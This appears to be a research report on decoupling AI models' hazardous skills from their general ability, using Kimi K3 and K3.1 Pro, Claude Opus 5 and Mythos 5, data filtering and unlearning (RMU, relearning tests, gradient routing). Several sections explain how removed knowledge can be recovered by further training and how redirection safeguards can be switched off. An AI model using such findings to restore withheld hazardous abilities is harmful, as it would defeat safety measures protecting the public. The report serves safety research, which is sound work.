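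Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim. There is some indirect evidence. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 could have picked this up through deliberate distillation or from Claude's answers on public web pages. In either case, the self-identification doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude's text.

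The filters did take effect on Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which has 80 tasks, some about security. Fable 5 triggered a fallback (apparently a switch to a weaker model) on 13 of these and refused one more. GPT-5.6 Sol's security filter stopped 10. Fable 5 also triggered fallbacks on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, where K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. So K3 did well on at least one kind of work where Fable 5's full answers were often unavailable.

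Anthropic says Moonshot targeted agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision, and doesn't mention cyberattacks. If that list is complete, Moonshot didn't ask for exploit material, and the filter had little to block. K3 would then be weak at exploits because Moonshot didn't ask about them, just as the developer in the earlier example didn't.

As support for the hypothesis, The Decoder points out that the agencies switched off the US models' outer safeguards for the tests, revealing skills that Moonshot could hardly have collected through a public service. This makes the hypothesis possible, but the US models would have scored just as high if Moonshot had never used Claude, so we can't tell from the result whether it did.

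### An older Kimi model with a similar profile

CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.

| | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (security) | 50.5 | 66.7 | −16.2 |
| Cybench (security) | 40.0 | 46.9 | −6.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 56.2 | 66.7 | −10.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.3 | 90.2 | −0.9 |
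| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 78.8 | +5.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 66.7 | +17.6 |

K2 Thinking matched or beat Opus 4 on exams but did worse on security. Predicting its security skill from its mathematics score would have given a much too high estimate. It was also worse at ordinary software work, which a filter against cyberattacks would be unlikely to block. Its weakness seems to have been in agentic work generally, so a gap between exam and security scores does not by itself show that the teacher model was filtered.

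K3 looks different because its reported software scores are close to the leaders'. Either Moonshot closed the gap in software but not in security, which would fit the filtered-teacher hypothesis better, or the public software tests overstate what K3 can do. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 make the second explanation plausible.

### Other explanations

Moonshot may simply have done less security training than its US competitors. None of its nine teachers specialized in security, although the coding teachers may have practiced some of it. No filter is needed to explain a skill that a developer didn't work on. (Moonshot later removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that was a deliberate choice for a different model.)

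A shortage of computing power could have a similar effect. Mythos Preview's successful runs on ExploitBench typically took 110 to 200 rounds of thinking and tool use, so a model that is slightly less reliable at each step will finish far fewer runs. K3 could therefore be slightly behind on general tests but far behind on full code execution. Kratsios also alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's newest chips. If so, a shortage is less likely, though Moonshot may still have fewer chips than a US company.

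The tests may also have understated what K3 can do. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the surrounding software doesn't pass its earlier reasoning back to it. UK AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its setup for earlier open models probably underestimated them slightly, because the institute made no special effort to improve their performance. Lee and Brumley found that with automatic coaching during the task, GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16. A poor match between model and software could therefore explain K3's shortfall against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap to the leaders, since coaching did not bring any of the public models to full code execution.

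UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their security tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability uses only ExploitBench, so it could be too low if K3 is unusually weak at browser flaws. The simulated network attack makes this less likely, because it tests different security skills and ranks the models in the same order. But both tests require long stretches of independent work, and UK AISI says of other open models that one that stalls partway through may lack either security skill or the ability to keep following a long plan.

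A Chinese open model can lag US models less in security than in general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to a US model from December 2025, but similar in cyber ability to one from February 2026. By that rough measure, it was about six months behind US models in general ability and about four months behind in security.

The existing scores fit weak agentic skill or little security training at least as well as they fit a filtered teacher, and neither of those requires the disputed claim about Claude. More specific tests could separate the three, since each predicts a different profile relative to US models with similar general scores:

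| Main cause | Private software tests | Security tasks that Claude's filters allow | Security tasks that they block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | similar | similar | weaker |
| Little security training | similar | weaker | weaker |
| Weak agentic skill | weaker | weaker | weaker |

Testers would need to repeat these comparisons with software that suits K3, to rule out a poor setup. A PortBench score for K3 would be a good start. Because the weights are public, researchers could also give K3 a modest amount of security training in a controlled setting. A large gain would suggest that K3 already had the general skills and lacked only security training. A small gain, like the one OpenAI got with gpt-oss, would suggest that weak general agentic skills were limiting its performance.

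Even the profile in the first row wouldn't prove that a filter caused it, because Moonshot might have avoided the same subjects on its own. Its training records could settle this if they included the questions it sent to Claude, the answers it received and the ones it used. Without those records, researchers could still measure the size of a filter's effect by distilling one teacher into three identical students: one with the filter on, one with it off, and one with it off but no security questions asked.

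## Withholding hazardous material from training

To measure the effect of filtering training data, a developer needs two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered. Researchers have trained such pairs to test withholding. In one study, models trained without certain biology texts showed little knowledge of the subject but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

The results for leading models are less clear. Two companies held back training on cyberattacks, but most of the affected models still became much better at them.

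### Filters and twins

A full test of withholding has five steps:

1. Choose a hazard test, and collect examples of the documents that teach the ability it measures.
2. Sort the training documents, and any training tasks, into harmless and hazardous.
3. Remove the hazardous ones, and replace them if the amount of training should stay the same.
4. Train the model.
5. Train a twin on the unsorted material with the same settings, and give both models the hazard test and a range of general tests.

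The developer then calculates two differences:

effect on the hazard = hazard score with the filter − hazard score of the twin

side effect = general score with the filter − general score of the twin

Withholding has caused decoupling if the first number is clearly negative and the second is close to zero. The twin serves as the baseline, as the fitted line did for the invented models in the first section. The developer measures what the hazard score would have been with the material left in, rather than predicting it from past models.

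Sorting is difficult because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose there are a billion documents, 1 in 1,000 of them hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of the hazardous ones but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It removes 950,000 hazardous documents and nearly 20 million harmless ones, and leaves 50,000 hazardous ones in. A stricter filter would leave fewer hazardous documents but remove more ordinary text about biology or programming, which could lower the general scores.

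### Models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out all five steps. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and withheld biology texts that could be relevant to weapons.

Their filter had two stages. The first checked each training document against a list of key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 91% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated whether each remaining document was hazardous. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labeled documents, some labeled by experts.

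Because the classifier had little to read, it used less than 1% of the computation used to train a model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Google DeepMind's researchers had expected thorough sorting to be expensive and somewhat inaccurate, but at this scale only their concern about accuracy seems justified.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% there. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining documents twice.

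The hazard test was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. It covers knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. One serious flaw is that always choosing the longest answer earns 46%. The researchers had trained their models only far enough to reach 50%, so a model could have scored almost that high without knowing any biology.

The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the options never appear together.

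On this second version, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. On the first, they scored below the unfiltered twin, though not as low as models the researchers had treated with a form of unlearning. Filtering did not lower scores on the 53 MMLU subjects unrelated to the filtered material, or on tests of common sense and reading. This is the profile of the invented model G, whose hazard score was far below what its index predicted.

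But the exam covers only factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological risk may also depend on interpreting images and using tools. The models were also weak for their size by 2025 standards. Several leading developers said around the same time that they filter their pretraining data, but according to the paper, none had said precisely what it removed or how well its filter worked.

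### Further training and open books

Anyone can train a downloaded model further, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the gap between the twins would survive this. They trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the withheld subject, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after the original training. But the extra text was less than a thousandth of the original training text, so the test doesn't show how much would be needed to close the gap completely.

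Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged. Training on the same articles quickly reversed the effects of the unlearning method, an example of relearning.

Withholding worked much less well when the models could look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. When the models also received further training, every safeguard failed. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search tool could find the information without a model, so the model might not add much. But a model's hazard score can still be far lower without documents than with them. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, better use of a web browser likewise accounted for part of the gain in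 biology.

Besides withholding hazardous material, the researchers tried teaching false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors in them, then mixed these into the final phase of training. This often raised the hazard scores of filtered models. The researchers suspect that text about biology, even when wrong, helped the models pick up on cues in the exam questions. If so, a model's hazard score can rise without the model learning anything true about the subject.

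Facts are probably the easiest thing to withhold, because a model can't infer the result of an experiment that is missing from its training data. Exploit development is harder to withhold because it depends heavily on programming, careful debugging and persistence, all of which developers want their models to have.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The closest thing to a twin experiment on a leading model comes from Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, most of it reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work.

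*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's report that its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as the company scaled up training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

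Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal, using an internal benchmark of exploit development for recently disclosed flaws. With three attempts at each task, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

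These scores suggest that the benchmark is very small. Solving 19, 17 and 7 out of 21 tasks would give 90.5%, 81.0% and 33%. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists two other models' scores on the same test, 85.7% and 57.1%, which match 18 and 12 out of 21.

If there are 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer when the material was withheld. If the versions differed only on those two tasks, and each was equally likely to go either way, the unfiltered version would win both a quarter of the time. The comparison is therefore compatible with no effect, or with one larger than the observed 9.5 points. The gain of ten tasks over Kimi K3 is much too large to be chance.

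The side effect is also unknown, because Maier's account has general scores only for the released version. If the removal also made the model slightly worse at ordinary programming, the two lost tasks might not be a case of decoupling. The released model can at least be set beside its predecessor:

| | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's test of long coding tasks | 56.0 | 61.2 |
| Agent Arena (improvement over the average model) | +0.9% | +5.1% |
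| Moonshot's exploit test | 33 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench | 32 | 74.7 |

The two ExploitBench scores may come from different setups, since UK AISI / CAISI measured the first and the second comes from the published table for K3.1 Pro. Even so, both hazard scores more than doubled in a model whose developer had tried to keep them low, while its score for long coding tasks rose by 5 points. Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, and a score changes fastest in the steep middle of its S-shaped curve. But a tester who saw only the coding score would hardly have expected such large increases.

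One Agent Arena measurement suggests where part of the improvement came from. Agent Arena ranks models using records of real work sessions, and IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro went from 4.5% below average to 7.9% above average in running system commands reliably. Ordinary weaknesses like this had held gpt-oss back in simulated attacks, and practice on harmless tasks can fix them.

The removal also came late, because K3.1 Pro started from K3 and kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were trained from scratch.

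Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that could do more in cyberattacks than any existing model, The Indian Express reports. The next table compares K3.1 Pro with three US models. The last column, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in real software into working exploits.

| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | Humanity's Last Exam (knowledge) | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
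|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 59.8 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 51.1 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 53.6 | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 83.0 | 30.4 |

K3.1 Pro is ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 as a coding agent but behind both on the exploit tests. The withholding may not be the cause, because K3 already had a similar profile and Moonshot had announced no such measures for it. K3.1 Pro also has the lowest knowledge score of the four. In the runs that produced the US models' general scores, a safety filter could pass a task to a weaker model, which may have lowered those scores.

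Coding skill is a poor predictor of exploit scores in any case. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 scored 42.3 and 41.8 on Terminal-Bench, but their exploit scores correspond to 18 and 12 solved tasks. DeepSeek's model did at least as well as K3.1 Pro on exploits despite trailing it by 23 points in coding.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic had tried to hold back the same skill six months earlier. In its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which means lowering them without lowering others. The announcement doesn't describe the method, which could have been withholding material, a later intervention or both.

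Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks, but its score on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, stayed flat. Coding and security skills had mostly risen together in earlier models, so this is the result we would expect if an attempt to selectively reduce security skills had worked.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the intervention contributed, because they have no version of Opus 4.7 without it for comparison. CyberGym is also a limited test because it measures whether a model can trigger a known flaw, which is only an early part of building an exploit. By July Anthropic had stopped using it because the best models were close to the maximum score.

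### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cybersecurity skill it has probably comes from general improvement. This is a weaker measure than Moonshot's, because a developer can leave out deliberate security training and still have plenty of security material in its web text and coding data.

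The natural comparison is with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept from general release. (Fable 5 is the public version of the same underlying model, with more safeguards.) Anthropic calculates its own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index from internal benchmarks, so the numbers aren't comparable with Epoch's:

| | Index | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
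| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |

Anthropic calculated the intervals by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals therefore show how much each value depends on the choice of benchmarks, and they overlap almost completely. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on Anthropic's trend line for index values over time, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it.

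Estimates of cyber skill based on this index would be about the same for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic compared the two models on several tests with the safeguards switched off. In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets about 830 starting points in open-source software and has to find a flaw and exploit it without hints. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser, and each model had 250 trials. On ExploitBench, each model had 410 attempts at the 41 flaws, and half of the attempts included automatic encouragement to continue. CyScenarioBench simulates attacks with many dependent stages.

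The last column shows how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 was covered by Opus 5:

share covered = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox, trials with any progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, milestones reached | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
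| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, tasks solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into complete exploits. This is especially clear in the Firefox results. Among trials in which a model made any progress, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%.

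The size of that gap is uncertain and depends on the test. The OSS-Fuzz counts are small, at four full exploits against thirteen, and two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. The Firefox gap of 36 percentage points is much more convincing. But on ExploitBench, which also tests exploits against a browser, Opus 5 produced three quarters as many full exploits as Mythos 5. It also came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym with a limit of two hours per task.

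Opus 5 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on three simulated network attacks. UK AISI tested an earlier version of Opus 5, and Anthropic reports the findings. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. In a 23-step attack on a better-defended network, it reached step 22, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model completed Cooling Tower, but Opus 5 got further on average.

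The institute builds these networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice and combine them over many steps, which probably requires planning and general computer skills more than the ability to write difficult new exploits. This would explain why a model with strong general skills and no deliberate security training does so well there. CyScenarioBench doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it also tests the planning of long operations and Opus 5 is well behind on it. But Anthropic used only nine of the benchmark's challenges.

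### Why the Claude comparison is not an experiment

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the gap in exploits as deliberate. The system card supports a weaker claim, because Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on different data, at different sizes and with different methods, and there is no otherwise identical version of Opus 5 that received security training.

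It's also unclear whether Mythos 5 received any special practice at attacks. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's cyber skill to general improvement. If the same is true of Mythos 5, then neither model had such practice, and something else must explain the difference between them.

One possible explanation is a general weakness that the index misses. Anthropic found that Opus 5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 on its automated biology and chemistry tests. It then had both models plan a 24-hour protein-design project on their own, with a goal of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none, because Opus 5 kept getting stuck in elaborate checks of its own work. Writing an exploit is also a long, open-ended project, so the same habit could make Opus 5 produce fewer exploits even if it had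 practiced them as much as Mythos 5. Three runs are very little evidence, though, and Opus 5 did well in UK AISI's long simulated attacks despite the habit.

Models with equal index values also differ in harmless skills. On Anthropic's hardest test of speeding up language model training, Opus 5 achieved a 14.2-fold speedup and Mythos 5 an 8.4-fold speedup. On a forecasting task, Opus 5's error was about a quarter larger than Mythos 5's. Residuals in both directions are normal, so a negative residual in exploit development doesn't have to come from anything Anthropic left out of training.

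Still, the pattern within the cyber scores is roughly what a lack of security practice would produce. Programmers often look for bugs, so ordinary coding practice should teach a model to find flaws. But they almost never need to turn a crash into control of a program, and Opus 5 is weakest relative to Mythos 5 at that stage. A lack of security practice is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the scores can't show how large a part.

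### How far general gains carry the skill

Opus 5 closed between 31% and 75% of the gap with Mythos 5 in full exploits, depending on the test, and nearly all of the gap in finding flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about 10 more tasks than K3, or 83% of the unfiltered version's gain of 12. Both results fit the explanation that benchmark scores correlate because the skills they test overlap, since each model gained much of the skill but not all of it.

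These percentages probably overstate what purely general training can do, because neither developer excluded security material from the start of training. K3.1 Pro inherited K3's knowledge, and Opus 5 could have learned a good deal about security from public text and code. Opus 4.8 may also be a misleadingly low baseline. If part of Anthropic's effort to reduce cyber skill in Opus 4.7 carried over to Opus 4.8, some of the later rise came from ending that effort rather than from general improvement.

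Even with these corrections, the absolute gains are large. Working Firefox exploits rose from 22 in 250 trials with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 50% on this test and assumed that a model without deliberate security training would stay below it, Opus 5 would still have crossed it, despite scoring 36 points lower than another model with the same index. A model with high enough general ability can be dangerous even if its hazard score is far below what that ability predicts.

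## Unlearning and what can be recovered

If tests show that a finished model has too much knowledge of a dangerous subject, the developer can train a new model without that material, at great expense, or try to remove the knowledge from the existing one, which is called unlearning. Unlearning is cheaper, sometimes taking only a few hundred training steps, and it can lower a hazard score almost to the level of guessing while general scores hardly change. But in most experiments, a little further training restores much of the knowledge, so unlearning probably hadn't removed it.

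### A forget term and a retain term

Most methods need two collections of text: a forget set on the hazardous subject and a retain set on other subjects. The computer then minimizes a sum:

unlearning loss = forget term + α × retain term

The number α sets how strongly training protects everything outside the hazardous subject. In gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, the forget term is the ordinary training loss on hazardous text with its sign reversed, so training makes that text less probable. The retain term is the ordinary loss on harmless text.

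Without a retain term, this kind of training can destroy a model's general abilities along with the targeted knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the reversed loss alone on Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Its score on WMDP-Bio, the exam from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing. But its MMLU score also fell, from 82.4% to 28.1%, and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 85.8% to zero. As *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) points out, a low WMDP score alone is not enough evidence of selective forgetting.

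### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known unlearning method along with WMDP, an exam of more than 3,600 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts removed anything too sensitive to publish.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called activations, and the later layers work with these. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) spoils the activations for hazardous text at one chosen layer:

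forget term = average over hazardous tokens of ‖new activations − c × u‖²

retain term = average over ordinary tokens of ‖new activations − original activations‖²

The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance. The original activations come from a frozen copy of the model. u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along u the activations should go.

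Suppose a token had only two activations instead of thousands. For a hazardous token they are (1, 2), and the target c × u is (6, 8). The squared distance between them is 5² + 6² = 61, which training reduces. For an ordinary token, the distance is measured from the original activations, so it starts at zero. If training shifts both activations by 0.1, the squared distance is just 0.02, but multiplying it by an α of 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for one model, adds 24 to the loss. Training can therefore move the activations a long way only for hazardous text.

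RMU changes only three neighboring layers, and within them only the blocks that researchers think store much of a model's knowledge. The later layers then receive unusually large activations that they can't use. An earlier version of the method steered the activations in a meaningful direction, toward those of a novice, but Li and colleagues found that the size of the activations mattered rather than their direction.

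The forget set consisted of biology papers and passages about attacking software, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. The training did not use the WMDP questions. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning.

| | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

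Unlearning lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the public biology questions and on 122 others that Li and colleagues had judged too sensitive to publish. Its chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, as it should have, because nobody tried to remove chemistry knowledge.

RMU was less precise with neighboring subjects. Yi-34B's score on MMLU's virology section fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, and its computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. These are two of MMLU's many subjects, so the overall score dropped by only 2 points.

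### Off the trend line

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which scored 83.4% on MMLU and 82.2% on WMDP-Bio. Across the four unmodified models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.97, and this line fits them to within 2.5 points:

predicted WMDP-Bio score = 0.71 × MMLU score + 24

After unlearning, the residuals are −33 for Zephyr, −43 for Yi and −38 for Mixtral. Adding these three versions to the original four models lowers the correlation to 0.52. Seven models are very few, but the cause of the drop is clear because each modified model can be compared with its original. RMU is designed to produce this kind of decoupling, since one of its two terms is meant to reduce the hazardous ability and the other to preserve everything else.

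The same pattern of scores can appear when a model has lost nothing. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects Zephyr's activations while it answers, without changing its weights. The WMDP-Cyber score falls from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the MMLU score goes from 58.9% to 58.1%. These results are about as good as RMU's, but anyone who can switch off the redirection can recover the original model.

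### Testing whether knowledge is gone

RMU changes the weights, so it could have removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues tried to read the correct answers from the activations of unlearned models, with hardly any success. But when they trained an unlearned model further on the security texts from the forget set, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered.

This kind of relearning test has a weakness. If the new text contains the answers, the model may have learned them again from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this:

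1. Choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Train it again on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Because the facts in step 3 don't reveal those in step 4, a model that does well must have had the tested facts in its weights. The researchers define removal more strictly, saying that an unlearning method has removed a fact only if the final weights would have been the same had the fact been different. Formally, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer must be zero.

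They measured the result with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after step 3 / accuracy of the original model after the same training

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because guessing on a four-option exam scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is still 80% of the original's lead over guessing. Even when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, further training restored most of the knowledge of the forgotten years.

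The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which may be little better than guessing. Experiments that first teach a model made-up facts and then remove them could therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed either. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide each fact separately, so that training on some facts wouldn't reveal the others.

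### Recovery from unrelated text

Training on unrelated text can't teach a model the facts it was made to forget, so if its performance on them recovers, that suggests the facts were still in the model. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the performance of models treated with RMU or another method. *BLUR* (2025) tested three more methods and found some recovery even with barely relevant text, and more with closely related text. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports one experiment in which accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to zero after unlearning and returned to 78.2% after relearning.

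Recovery can also happen by accident. Jin and colleagues unlearned biology in three open models, then gave them ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens with the life-science material left out. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for RMU and for their own method, REX, which stores hazardous knowledge in removable parts of the network.

| | Original | After unlearning | After ordinary training |
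|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, RMU | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5, REX | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, RMU | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Intern-S2, REX | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, RMU | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4, REX | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

The RMU models regained between 64% and 97% of what they had lost in biology, and between 37% and 67% of what they had lost in cybersecurity. Gemma 4 scored lower in biology right after RMU than right after REX, but after the ordinary training the RMU version scored much higher than the REX version, so the first score was a poor predictor of how long the effect would last.

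### Distilling an unlearned model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that changing a model's answers may not remove what it has learned. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, on Korean text as well as English. When they later trained both models on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster, which showed that its weights still contained something useful for Korean that had not appeared in its outputs.

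A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggests that unlearning is more durable when the unlearned model is then distilled into a fresh one. The fresh model learns only from what the teacher still expresses, so it does not acquire the knowledge hidden in the teacher's weights.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

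damaged weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × s × random noise

The value m runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (a completely new start), and s sets the scale of the noise. A larger m makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more computation. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining used. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

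Those results come from small models and from skills that are easy to separate. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

### Removable parts

Another approach is to control where a model stores hazardous knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) let the texts to be forgotten update only a chosen region of a small network, then deleted that region. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a refined version to try to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each block for biology, and set these to zero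 after training.

After RMU, an ordinary model needed 50 steps of further training to regain its original knowledge of biology. The model with the deleted region needed 350, the same as a model never trained on articles about biology or related subjects. However, the model with the deleted region required about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

This approach also tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. When a filter misses a hazardous document, the whole model learns from it. But once a region specializes in a subject, unlabeled texts on that subject mostly update the same region. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens.

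In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off, so approved researchers could use the virology module while the public couldn't. One training run gave about the same result as five runs on differently filtered data. The largest models had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues don't know how later training would affect the separation. Anthropic, which worked on the method, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any production model.

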